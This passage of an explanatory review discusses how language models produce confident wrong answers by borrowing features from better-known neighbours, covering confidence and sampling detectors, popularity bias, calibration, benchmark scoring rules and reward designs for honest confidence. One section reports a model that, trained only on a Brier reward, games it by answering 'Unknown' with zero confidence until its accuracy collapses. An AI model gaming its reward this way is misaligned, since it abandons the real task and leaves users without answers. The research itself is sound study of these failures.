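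Huang and colleagues tested whether anything still separates right answers from wrong ones at such high confidence, using 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from each of two instruction-following models. They tested agreement among ten samples and *entropy*, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability.

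| Signal | AUROC, Mistral-7B | AUROC, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | 0.535 | 0.516 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.661 | 0.723 |
| Entropy at the final layer | 0.686 | 0.732 |

Sampling was nearly useless here, but the way the answers were chosen made that likely. Huang and colleagues apparently kept only wrong answers that had already appeared in at least five samples. The 95% cut-off also favours answers the model tends to repeat. A three-token answer with an average of 95% per token has a total probability of about 86%, so the model will usually repeat it whether or not it is right.

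The sampling figures are also inconsistent. For Mistral, the paper lists a false-alarm rate of 8% when the detector catches 95% of the errors, which would require an AUROC of at least 0.87, but the reported AUROC is lower. The low AUROC fits the other evidence better, since in a separate experiment 68% of Mistral's very confident errors persisted when the model answered again with moderate randomness.

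Entropy was the best of these signals, but it barely improved on the answer's own probability. When Huang and colleagues discarded the 20% of very confident answers with the highest entropy, accuracy rose modestly, from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen.

Classifiers trained on Mistral's hidden states did somewhat better, with AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.81 depending on the layer. Such classifiers need labelled examples, and they may learn which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. A classifier that detected only that a subject was obscure could score well above 0.5 without any information about the particular answer.

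### When the wrong answer is popular

In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) measured models' confidence when a better-known wrong answer was available. They wrote several multiple-choice versions of each question, with the same correct answer but different wrong options. They scored each option's popularity from 0 to 1 using Wikipedia page views, and measured confidence as the probability a model gave to the option it chose. Across 22 open models, confidence stayed between about 0.54 and 0.59 however popular the chosen option was, while accuracy fell from 0.45 for obscure choices to 0.03 for very popular ones.

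The test's design causes much of that fall. In the hardest version, every wrong option is more popular than the right one. In one of the source datasets, only about 4% of right answers have a popularity above 0.7, so a model that chooses a very popular option there is almost certain to be wrong. Accuracy on that dataset rose from 0.46 for obscure choices to 0.57 for moderately popular ones, then dropped to 0.035 for very popular ones.

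Comparing versions of the same question is fairer. If models tend to choose more popular options, their accuracy should be lower when all the wrong options are more popular than the right one than when all are less popular. The average accuracy of the 22 models barely differed, at 43.8% with the more popular wrong options and 43.3% with the less popular ones. Some larger commercial models did score lower with the more popular wrong options. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 58.7% against 67.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 55.4% against 64.6%. The wrong options may also differ in ways other than popularity. A world-famous name can be easier to rule out than an obscure one, as it was in the questions about pairs of scientists.

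The lack of change in the models' confidence is more informative than the fall in their accuracy. In the hardest version, the models gave very popular choices an average probability of 0.52 and obscure choices 0.53, even though nearly all the popular choices were wrong and almost half the obscure ones were right. A user who saw only the probabilities would have no reason to trust the popular choices less.

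Lack of knowledge doesn't explain all these errors. When given options, five models chose wrongly on 48% of the questions they had answered correctly without options. This resembles overshadowing. Testing the same questions with less popular wrong options would show how much their popularity contributed.

In another version, the right answer was "none of the above". Models chose it only 11% of the time and picked the most popular name 34%, which leaves an average of about 27% for each of the other two names. Their main error was therefore choosing any name at all, and their preference for the popular one was mild.

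Abdallah and colleagues also built a correction, PopDebias, which lowers the probability of popular options by an amount fitted to a small set of questions with known answers. It raised average accuracy from 43.8% to 75.8% in the hardest version. But the correct answer in that version is always the least popular option, so a rule that picked the least popular option and ignored the question could score 100%. The gain was 7 points when the wrong options were chosen at random. The method also needs a list of options, which a person asking an ordinary question doesn't supply.

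### Asking the model how sure it is

Stated confidence is easier to obtain than probabilities, which many companies don't reveal, but it has been a poor guide to accuracy on unfamiliar subjects. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,064 questions about local history, customs and language from native sources in 11 language groups. Most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time even when they reported more than 90% confidence. Expected calibration error was 34 points for GPT-5.2, 39 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68 for Qwen3-Next.

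Stated confidence can be badly calibrated and still help find errors. A model that reported 95% for every right answer and 91% for every wrong one would have an AUROC of 1, even if most of its answers were wrong. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested the model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple makes available to app developers on its devices. Its stated confidence was badly calibrated and also didn't help find errors, averaging 98.8% on factual questions with an AUROC of 0.47. A classifier trained on 15 features that a user could notice, such as length, hedging and stated confidence, separated confident correct answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.55.

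Models also differ in how readily they decline to answer. On MSQA, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 48.1% of questions correctly and 34.1% incorrectly, and declined 17.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 39.5% correctly and 21.7% incorrectly, and declined 38.8%. The newer model declined 21 percentage points more often, with 12.4 points fewer wrong answers and 8.6 points fewer right ones. The two models may differ in what they know, so this is only a rough measure of how well the newer one picks the questions to decline.

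### Where repeated sampling works

Sampling worked much better than stated confidence on Apple's model. Pandey and colleagues drew five answers to each question and measured how well the answers agreed. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.749 on trivia and 0.789 on arithmetic word problems, compared with 0.529 and 0.519 for stated confidence. Response length was the only other signal of much use, and only on arithmetic, where its AUROC was 0.680.

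The system was then set to abstain when its samples disagreed too much. On 103 factual questions, wrong answers fell from 59 to 5, but correct answers also fell from 44 to 24 (calculated from the reported percentages). On 76 questions with a false premise, such as a question about a place that doesn't exist, confident false answers fell from 75% to 2.6%. The model should not have answered any of these 76 questions, so a system that always abstained would have done even better.

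The false-premise questions are relevant to borrowing because any answer that accepts the premise is inferred or invented. Repeated sampling exposed nearly all of these answers, which suggests that they had no dominant source. An answer borrowed from a strong neighbour should be more stable, like GPT-2 XL's answers about made-up people under several wordings of a question.

The audit by Pandey and colleagues and the test by Huang and colleagues reached opposite conclusions about sampling largely because they applied it to different answers. Huang and colleagues started with answers that had a probability of at least 95%, which left little disagreement to measure. Pandey and colleagues applied it to all the answers of a small Apple model. The model stated nearly the same confidence for all of them, but repeated sampling showed that many were unstable. Darshan and colleagues also included both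 kinds of error, and their overall AUROCs for PopQA mostly lie between the other two results.

MSQA provides indirect evidence that many errors about unfamiliar subjects vary between repeated answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers per question and scored each model on its best and its worst. They interpret the large gap between the two scores as a sign of unstable knowledge, but any model whose answers vary would show a large gap. If a model had a 60% chance of being right on every try, at least one of eight answers would be right 99.9% of the time, and all eight would be right 1.7% of the time. Such variation helps a detector only if wrong answers vary more than right ones, and the best and worst scores don't show whether they do.

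### Whether models act on their own confidence

A model might have a useful measure of its own uncertainty but fail to report it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) compared the probability GPT-4o assigned to its answers with its later decisions to abstain. The four-option questions asked for obscure facts, such as who won a particular engineering award in 2010. After adjustment on separate questions, the probability of the chosen option separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90.

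When given the option to abstain, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. A 10-percentage-point rise in its earlier confidence made it about 12 points less likely to abstain. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or topic did.

But GPT-4o didn't use this information well. Its accuracy was 63.7% when it had to answer every question and 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. If it had answered the same number of questions but picked those with the highest probabilities, its accuracy would have been about 94%, assuming the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. Part of the shortfall may come from the instructions, which warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

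To test whether confidence affects abstention causally, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B along the average difference between its hidden states in high- and low-confidence cases. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed hardest towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time when pushed hardest towards high confidence. The changes were at most 6% of the hidden state's size, much smaller than in the first experiments on recognising a subject, so the result is less open to the objection that steering pushes signals to unnatural values. But the high- and low-confidence cases were chosen partly by how much probability the model gave to abstaining, so the direction may encode the decision to abstain as well as confidence in the answer.

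Kumaran and colleagues found that models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than their probabilities did, but it still helped predict when the models would abstain, even after accounting for those probabilities. The models' hidden states held more information about confidence than either measure. A model whose stated confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy may therefore still have an internal sign that an answer is wrong.

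The high AUROC may not carry over to borrowed answers. Each question had one wrong option similar to the right answer, one less similar and one unrelated. For the engineering award, the unrelated option was "Golden Gate". A model can confidently and correctly reject that option without knowing who won. Borrowing would matter most when a model chooses between the right answer and the similar one, and the AUROC for that choice could be much lower.

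### Matching the detector to the error

Classifying errors by behaviour, as Darshan and colleagues do, shows which ones sampling can catch. Classifying them by content comes closer to identifying borrowing. Huang and colleagues sorted 500 very confident errors into four types:

| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A close neighbour in the same narrow field | 44.2% | Ian Fleming for John le Carré |
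| A more prominent or typical member of the category | 31.8% | Saskatoon for Regina as the capital of Saskatchewan |
| A prominent contemporary | 14.6% | Yukio Mishima for Yasunari Kawabata as winner of the 1968 Nobel Prize in Literature |
| A plausible number or a similar-sounding name | 9.4% | An invented founding year for a university |

The first three types make up about 91% of the errors and look like borrowing or overshadowing. But a wrong answer to a question about a novelist is usually another novelist, so many errors would look like this even if the model picked at random within the right class. The errors would be evidence of borrowing only if the neighbour appeared more often than other candidates of the same kind. Huang and colleagues also didn't check how often the models had seen each name in training.

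MSQA sorts wrong answers by content, which has a similar limit. Of the wrong answers, 47.3% misidentified a cultural practice, belief or symbol, 21.1% confused historical events or dates, and 19.0% mismatched a local term or idiom. If a model named the wrong festival, the error would fall into the first group whether the model had borrowed the festival from a better-known culture or made it up.

Huang and colleagues provide a more useful clue by checking how highly the model ranked the right answer. In about half of the very confident errors on TriviaQA, whose questions are mostly about better-known subjects, the right answer's first token was among the model's top five candidates. On PopQA, the share was only 21% to 28%. When the right answer ranks high, the model may have learned the fact but ranked another answer above it, although an answer can also rank high just because it is common.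 A low rank suggests that the model has learned little about the fact.

Together, these classifications suggest different checks for different errors:

| Kind of error | Most promising check |
|---|---|
| The wrong answer changes between attempts | Repeated sampling |
| The wrong answer repeats, but with moderate probability | The answer's probability or entropy, where available |
| The wrong answer repeats with very high probability | Hidden states, or an outside source |
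| The model knows the right fact but another answer displaces it | A separate question about the fact, or masking words as CoDA does |
| The model learned a widespread false statement | An outside source |

A borrowed answer with a strong neighbour would fall in the third row, which is the hardest case. That row includes many of the "stubborn" errors that *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* describes. The detector for blended images has the same weakness.

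Evidence from hidden states is mixed for this case. Huang and colleagues' classifiers did moderately well on very confident errors, but Cheang and colleagues found that detectors did poorly on wrong answers closely associated with the subject. Outside sources don't depend on the model's confidence, but they can have little information about rare subjects. In MSQA, giving models web search results raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and Doubao 2.0 Lite by 4 to 5 points but did not improve DeepSeek V3.2's score.

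### Rare, inferred or wrong

A detector might respond to the subject being rare, the answer being inferred, or the answer being wrong. These often occur together, but each can occur without the others. A model may recall an obscure writer's birthplace from a single clear biography. It may infer a famous writer's favourite food from her nationality because none of the many texts about her mention it. An inferred answer can also be right, as when a model infers that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden.

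Nearly all the tests above score a signal only by whether it finds wrong answers, so a good detector of inference can score poorly. Suppose a model gives 100 inferred answers, of which 95 are right, and 100 recalled answers, of which 98 are right. A signal that perfectly identified the inferred answers would have an AUROC of only 0.61 for finding wrong ones, because it would flag 95 correct answers along with 5 wrong ones.

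A signal that responds only to how rare a subject is will still find wrong answers fairly well wherever models know less about rare things. Signals for recognising a subject may work this way, and so may classifiers trained on hidden states. If so, they would miss borrowed features in answers about familiar subjects and wrongly flag obscure facts that the model has learned.

Few of these studies label any errors as borrowed, and none labels correct answers as recalled or inferred. Their AUROCs therefore show how well a signal detects errors in a particular mixture of answers, but don't show how well it would detect borrowed errors.

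## How to measure borrowing

A model's confidence can match its accuracy over a whole test and still be far off in the cases where borrowing fails. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. In 900 of them the target has the feature that is typical of its category, and the model gets 95% right. In the other 100 the target is an exception, and the model gets 15% right. Overall, it gets 870 right, or 87%. If its confidence is 87% on every question, its expected calibration error is zero, but it is overconfident by 72 points on the exceptions and underconfident by 8 points on the other 900.

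One remedy is to measure calibration separately within groups of questions. *Multicalibration*, introduced by Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues in 2018, requires good calibration in every group of a large collection, and the groups may overlap. Within each group, when the model gives answers with confidence *v*, the share that are correct must be close to *v*, for every value of *v*. The model in the example fails this standard if the exceptions are one of the groups.

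But it would be unfair to include exceptions as a group if the model cannot identify them, and a model that could would usually be able to give the right answer too. The groups should be ones a model can identify without the answer, such as rare targets with a close and much more common neighbour. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 questions are about such targets, and 80 of these are exceptions. At the same rates of accuracy as before, the model gets 114 of the 120 non-exceptions and 12 of the 80 exceptions right, or 63% of the group. It gets 744 of the other 800 questions right, or 93%. If it stated 63% confidence for the first group and 93% for the second, it would be calibrated on both. Its AUROC would rise from 0.5 to about 0.71, although it would have no more information about any particular target than before.

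Each group needs enough questions to measure its accuracy. With 200 questions, an accuracy of 63% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so a test of ordinary size has too few questions to measure many small groups.

### Naming the neighbour in advance

Even perfect calibration within the group of 200 would not show how many of its 74 wrong answers came from the common neighbour. A test of borrowing has to record each wrong answer and compare it with a prediction. The design proposed below combines existing methods and has no results yet.

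One way to measure borrowing is to ask a model for the birthplaces of obscure writers who were born in Finland but have Swedish names. Before seeing the answers, someone names a common neighbour for each writer, such as a famous author of similar books who was born in Sweden. Someone who chose the neighbour afterwards could find a famous writer to match almost any wrong birthplace.

The next step is to estimate how often each writer appears in the training data. With open data, such as OLMo's, researchers can count the documents that mention both the writer and the birthplace, as Kandpal and colleagues did with quiz questions. When the data is private, they need a stand-in for this count. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses how central a subject's page is in Wikipedia's network of links. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines seven statistics, including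 page views and the length of the article.

The questions should cover both features that the neighbour shares with the target and features on which they differ. A test with only distinguishing features would make borrowing look purely harmful. Suppose a model gets 50% of questions right for obscure writers with no close neighbour, 80% where a neighbour agrees with the target, and 20% where it differs. If the questions are otherwise equally hard, the neighbour raises accuracy by 30 points where it agrees and lowers it by 30 where it differs. If neighbours agree with their targets on nine features out of ten, the net gain is 24 points. These figures also imply that, where the neighbour agrees, about 30 of every 80 correct answers depended on it, so even correct answers give some information about how much the model infers from the neighbour.

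Researchers also need to test what the model knows about each writer separately. If it can't give the neighbour's birthplace, it has nothing to borrow, so the pair isn't useful. If it can confirm in a separate question, like Hu and colleagues' fact probes about scientists, that the obscure writer was born in Finland, a wrong answer in the main test points to overshadowing rather than a gap in its knowledge. The separate questions should include false versions of the facts, because otherwise a model that agrees with everything would pass.

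The test also needs control targets, because a model might answer "Sweden" for many Nordic writers whether or not they resemble a Swedish one. Suitable controls would be equally obscure writers who were also born in Finland, but whose common neighbours come from somewhere else, such as Russia. Suppose the model answers "Sweden" for 45 of 100 writers with Swedish neighbours and for 10 of 100 controls. The *borrowing rate* is the difference:

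45% − 10% = 35 percentage points.

Counting only the 45 matches would have overstated the neighbour's effect. The relative hallucination rate R doesn't subtract a baseline, which hardly matters for random sequences but does matter for real people. The margin of error here is about 11 points, so the true excess is probably between 24 and 46 points. The margin would be wider if the 100 answers came from 20 writers with five questions each, because errors about the same writer tend to occur together.

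The same data allow a check in the opposite direction. The answer "Russia" should be more common among the controls than among the writers with Swedish neighbours. If it isn't, the model may just tend to answer "Sweden" when given a Swedish name.

### What else could produce the excess

An excess of 35 points could come from a whole category rather than one famous writer, since Swedish names in general suggest Sweden. Researchers could tell the two apart by choosing features that distinguish the neighbour from the rest of its category. Red shoulders are unusual among black birds, so a red patch on an oriole points to the red-winged blackbird, whereas a black body could come from almost any of its relatives.

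The result can also be distorted if the model declines to answer more often for one group than the other. Suppose it answers for 90 of the writers with Swedish neighbours but only 40 of the controls. Among the answers it gave, the matching shares are 50% and 25%, so the excess is 25 points, rather than 35 when the declined questions are included. Both figures are worth reporting.

Changing the prompt can nearly remove this problem. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, Epoch AI began in August 2026 to tell models taking this test of factual knowledge that they are playing a guessing game with no penalty for mistakes. The share of questions that models declined fell from 15% on average to under 1%. Before the change, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%, so comparing their wrong answers would have been almost meaningless. Running the borrowing test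 with and without the instruction would show both what a model borrows when pushed to answer and how much of that would reach users.

The questions should not list possible answers. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) compared nine models on open questions and on the same kind of questions with wrong options added. The options raised accuracy by up to 460% in relative terms and cut expected calibration error by up to 90%. An option such as "Sweden" would also put the neighbour's feature into the prompt, when the test is meant to show whether the model supplies it from training.

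### Giving no credit for good guesses

It is hard to tell whether a model knows a rare target, because a good guess looks like knowledge. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, address this with NameRank, a score for how widely models recognise a name. They asked 36 language models about each of 4,685 people, tools, papers and other subjects, and supplied a short description, such as a person's job and field. Another model judged the responses and credited only those with at least one specific, true fact about that exact subject that a model could not guess or work out from the description.

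A subject's NameRank is the share of the 36 models that earned credit. Well-known machine learning methods averaged 0.92, working researchers 0.40, and gold medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad 0.12.

This rule gives no credit for correct inferences, such as "Sweden" for Astrid Lindgren, so NameRank measures recall more closely than ordinary accuracy does.

Li and Shi checked the rule by asking about invented subjects. Invented people and tools scored 0.02 or less. Invented papers scored 0.06, because a descriptive title lets a model guess what the paper contains. In a borrowing test, invented names would give a baseline score and also show whether training on the real subjects affects the answers. If a model answered "Sweden" as often for invented writers with Swedish names as for the real ones, that training would have had little effect.

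That comparison only works with models that will answer questions about invented subjects. Bang and colleagues found that 13 models from 2024 and earlier gave information about non-existent things in 7% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. Telling models to guess would help here too.

An earlier version of NameRank's scoring gave credit for how much of a reference biography a response covered. When Li and Shi added a person's best-known creation to the prompt, that person's score seemed to rise, but the models were only repeating the creation's name from the prompt. Under the stricter rule, the average change was −0.01. A judge in the borrowing test would likewise have to ignore anything the question supplied.

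Asking models what they know cannot replace this kind of test. Li and Shi asked models which of two names they recognised better. Each model's choices correlated at about 0.6 with how widely known the names were among all 36 models, but hardly at all with which names that model had itself recognised.

Popularity is also an unreliable guide to what models have learned. A website that tracked appointments for US visas had a peak audience of nearly a million but scored only 0.39. Li and Shi suggest that people passed on what the site did rather than its name. For researchers, no citation-based measure explained much more than a fifth of the variation in recognition. Sorting targets by page views or similar stand-ins for training frequency could therefore put many in the wrong group. This is a good reason to start with models whose training data is open.

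NameRank alone can't measure borrowing. One fact is enough for recognition, so a model may recognise a writer but be unable to give her birthplace. The judge gives a biography of the wrong person zero, the same score as "unknown". A borrowing test would have to keep those biographies and check whether their details belong to the neighbour named in advance.

KGHaluBench distinguishes two kinds of wrong response by first checking whether a response resembles the subject's Wikipedia description at all, and then checking individual facts. But if a model described an obscure Finnish novelist using details from a famous Swedish one, the response might pass the first check because the two writers are similar. The borrowed details would then count as ordinary factual errors.

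### Grading pictures

The same design would work for image generators. Researchers would ask for a rare bird many times, record the colour of its shoulder in each picture, and compare the results with pictures of control species. Automatic metrics, which score how well a picture fits a prompt, would cost less than having people check every picture, but they may give typical pictures higher scores.

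*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tests metrics on ProtoBias, a collection of 45,400 pairs of generated images. In one example, the prompt asks for a bird on a rock with a tree stump in a certain position. One picture shows a penguin with the stump in the right place, and the other shows a robin with the stump in the wrong place. Both animals are birds, but only the penguin picture fits the prompt. A metric fails if it scores the robin picture at least as high as the penguin picture.

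These are the failure rates on 900 pairs that people also judged, with a range where Roy and colleagues tested more than one metric of the same type:

| Type of metric | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between picture and text, such as CLIPScore | 49–75% | 61–72% | 57–68% |
| Models trained on human preferences | 48–75% | 52–66% | 38–69% |
| A model that answers a question about the picture (VQAScore) | 49% | 53% | 45% |
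| General models as judges (GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-4B) | 44–73% | 49–62% | 46–68% |
| ProtoScore, trained on pairs of this kind | 5% | 9% | 2% |
| Human majority | 9% | 14% | 18% |

The human figures include cases where most people chose neither picture, so they do not all reflect a preference for the typical one.

A metric that ignored the stump and had no bias toward either bird would fail about half the time. GPT-5's failure rates of 44% to 49% could therefore mean that it often missed the detail. CLIPScore's 75% failure rate on animals is harder to explain that way and suggests a bias toward the familiar animal.

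ProtoBias doesn't test whether metrics reward borrowed features. Its planted errors are always in the scene, such as the number of stones or the position of a lamp, and the robin itself is shown correctly. A more direct test would name a rare species in the prompt and pair an accurate picture of it with one that has the shoulder colour of a common, similar species. Metrics would probably do badly on that test too, since the wrong picture would look more like the photographs they were trained on, but the ProtoBias results don't show this.

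For now, it would be safer to have people answer a narrow question, such as whether the shoulder patch is red or yellow. An automatic grader could replace them if it answered correctly on real photographs of both species. It should be tested especially on the rare one, because a vision model biased toward red may answer "red" even when the patch is yellow. ProtoScore's low failure rates don't make it suitable, because Roy and colleagues trained it on about 12,000 examples with the same kinds of planted error and describe it as only a first attempt.

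### What current benchmarks reward

The best-known tests of factual knowledge were not designed to measure borrowing, and most of their scoring rules reward it if the borrowed answers are right often enough. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), by Haas, Yona and colleagues, contains 1,000 short questions, many on obscure subjects, and each answer is graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly.

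Two models can get nearly the same F1 even if one answers wrongly far more often, a difference that matters a great deal when measuring borrowed features. Claude Opus 4 scored 28.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 28.2, but Claude declined most of the questions and answered about 16% of all questions wrongly, while Gemini attempted nearly all of them and answered about 69% wrongly.

F1 also rewards guesses that are usually wrong. It equals twice the number of correct answers divided by the sum of all questions and attempted questions. Answering one more question therefore raises F1 on average if the chance of being right is more than half the current F1. If a model has an F1 of 60%, for example, a guess with a 31% chance of being right raises its score on average. Epoch AI runs the same questions but reports only the share answered correctly, so any guess with some chance of being right helps.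 This scoring suits the instruction to guess, which is meant to measure how much a model can produce when pushed to answer.

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) penalise wrong answers more heavily. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one, and declining earns nothing, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. They also tell models that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero on its scale from −100 to 100, and the best score was 4.8.

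Models have improved a lot since then. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, lists a top score of 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon on its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, even though the current version leaves out questions that had become too easy. The highest accuracy is 68%, for Claude Fable 5.1. The *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, so it nearly always declines or gives a partial answer when it can't give the right one.

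Artificial Analysis also uses the test in its overall ranking of models, where accuracy counts for 10% and avoiding hallucinations for 5%, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page. Whether a guess helps a model's ranking then depends on the model's other answers. If a model has 50% accuracy and a 30% hallucination rate, its guesses have to be right at least about 59% of the time to help.

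In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested models on 20 datasets that include more than 35,000 questions models should not answer, such as those with false premises or missing details. The main score is the share of these questions that a model declines. They found that extra training in reasoning made models decline 24% less often on average. None of the six situations the benchmark covers includes questions like where an obscure writer was born, which have a definite answer that the model may or may not have learned.

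| Score | Chance of being right above which a guess raises the score |
|---|---|
| Share of all questions answered correctly | 0% |
| F1, for a model with an F1 of 60% | 30% |
| AA-Omniscience net score | 50% |
| AA-Omniscience as part of the overall ranking, for the model described above | 59% |
| AbstentionBench, on questions with no valid answer | A guess never helps |

In the invented test of 1,000 questions, the model was right about 63% of rare targets with a common neighbour. Answering would raise its expected score under each of the first four rules, even though it would be wrong about 85% of the exceptions. Rewarding these answers is reasonable, because an answer with a 63% chance of being right is often useful. But a rising score is not enough to conclude that a model borrows less.

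The published scores also don't show which wrong answer a model gave. AA-Omniscience grades partly correct answers separately, but it grades every wrong answer as "incorrect", whether the answer is true of a similar subject or of nothing. AbstentionBench records whether the model declined and, for questions with a known answer, whether it was right. MSQA sorts wrong answers by content, but not by whether they match a particular similar subject.

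Artificial Analysis has a multiple-choice version of AA-Omniscience in which some models give a probability for every option. If one of the options were the answer for a similar but more common thing, researchers could measure how much probability a model gave it. But the questions are private, and the score uses only the probability of the option the model chose.

The definitions in HalluLens come closer to separating recall from correctness. Bang and colleagues count a statement as a hallucination if it is inconsistent with the model's training data or its prompt, whether or not it is true. A model that repeats a popular falsehood from its training data is therefore wrong but not hallucinating. But their test of short questions grades answers against Wikipedia, so a correct inference gets the same grade as a recalled fact.

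Epoch AI's logs record each model's answers, so researchers could use them for an easy first version of the borrowing test. About 350 of the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified ask for a person or a place. For each of these, researchers could name a neighbour and its answer without looking at the logs, then count how often the models gave the neighbour's answer and compare that with the results for control questions.

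Such a count would overstate how often borrowing fails, because Haas and colleagues favored questions that models got wrong. Among similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly, and they dropped others that leading models all got right. Filtering the 100 unsighted species in the eye-ring example this way would remove the 95 correct inferences and leave the five exceptions, so borrowing would seem to fail every time.

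Other benchmarks have the same problem. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the questions that had become too easy from AA-Omniscience. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test that also keeps only questions that are hard for models. Its answers all come from Wikipedia, so the facts were probably in the models' training data, which makes the test useful for studying facts that a model was trained on but can't produce. To measure how often borrowing helps, researchers would have to choose the targets and features before testing any model, and keep the easy questions.

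## Training models to say when they are extrapolating

Developers can use a scoring rule to train a model as well as to test it. In reinforcement learning, a model answers each training question several times, a checker scores the answers, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. If the score counts only correct answers, the model learns to guess about subjects it has little information about. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 change the score so that expressing uncertainty can earn a better score. These methods target wrong answers in general rather than borrowed features.

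### What a wrong answer should cost

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points, and abstaining earns 0. If an answer has a chance *q* of being right, its expected score is

*q* − *L*(1 − *q*),

which is above zero when *q* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, derive this threshold. It is 50% for *L* = 1, 75% for *L* = 3 and 90% for *L* = 9.

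The penalty only deters a model from answering if its estimate of *q* is realistic. In the invented test of 1,000 questions, the model was 87% confident on every question but right on only 15% of the exceptions. With *L* = 3, its expected score per answer is 0.87 − 3 × 0.13 = +0.48 points, so it answers every question. On the exceptions, it averages 0.15 − 3 × 0.85 = −2.40 points. Over the whole test it still earns 480 points, because it gains 720 on the typical cases and loses 240 on the 100 exceptions. Training on this reward would therefore favour answering everything over abstaining on everything. To score higher, the model has to find some difference between the questions it gets right and those it gets wrong.

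### Rewarding honest confidence

A *proper scoring rule* gives the best average score to a forecaster who reports the true probability. The best-known example is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the stated confidence *c* and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. For an answer with a chance *q* of being right, the average is

*q*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *q*)*c*² = (*c* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

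The last term doesn't depend on *c*, so the score is lowest when *c* = *q*. A model that gives a confidence of 87% to answers that are right 15% of the time averages 0.65, compared with 0.13 if it gave 15%. If the score used the plain gap instead of its square, a forecaster whose answers are right 63% of the time would do best by always claiming 100%.

The Brier score also rewards a model for separating reliable answers from unreliable ones, which expected calibration error does not. A model could be perfectly calibrated on the invented test in three ways. Assigning 87% confidence to every answer gives a Brier score of 0.113. Assigning 63% to rare targets with a close common neighbour and 93% to the rest gives 0.099. Assigning 15% to exceptions and 95% to everything else would give 0.056, but the model would have to recognise the exceptions.

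Training a model only for calibration can make it useless. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained a version of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters on four sets of questions. When they rewarded it only for its Brier score, or for a similar logarithmic score, it became almost perfectly calibrated, but its accuracy fell to 0.03% or less on every set. A model can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong, such as "Unknown", with zero confidence. If it instead tries to answer and correctly reports a probability *q* of being right, its average penalty is *q*(1 − *q*), which is worse unless the model is certain.

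*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by combining the two goals. Its method, RLCR, gives 1 point for a right answer and then subtracts the Brier score. If the model accurately states its chance *q* of being right, its expected reward is *q* − *q*(1 − *q*), or *q*². This rises with *q*, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

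Weighting the Brier penalty too heavily can make a model less accurate. Tan and colleagues also tried doubling the penalty, which makes the expected reward *q*(2*q* − 1). That is negative when *q* is below 50%, so a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a higher reward. On questions about supplied passages, accuracy was 53.0% for easy questions and 9.6% for hard ones, compared with 62.7% and 21.0% after training on correctness alone. Accuracy fell almost to zero on one set of maths problems but hardly changed on another. This flaw would probably reduce accuracy most on rare subjects, where a model's best answer is often less than 50% likely to be right.

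### What models learn from unfamiliar examples

A model's behaviour on unfamiliar questions also depends on the examples developers use to fine-tune it. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied this in Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They argued that when fine-tuning includes questions far outside a model's knowledge, the model struggles to learn the individual answers but can learn what sort of answer such questions usually get. It then answers any unfamiliar question with that kind of "blind guess".

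They tested this with multiple-choice questions. In one version of the fine-tuning data, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. As the test questions became less familiar, each model's predictions approached the mix of answers to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data.

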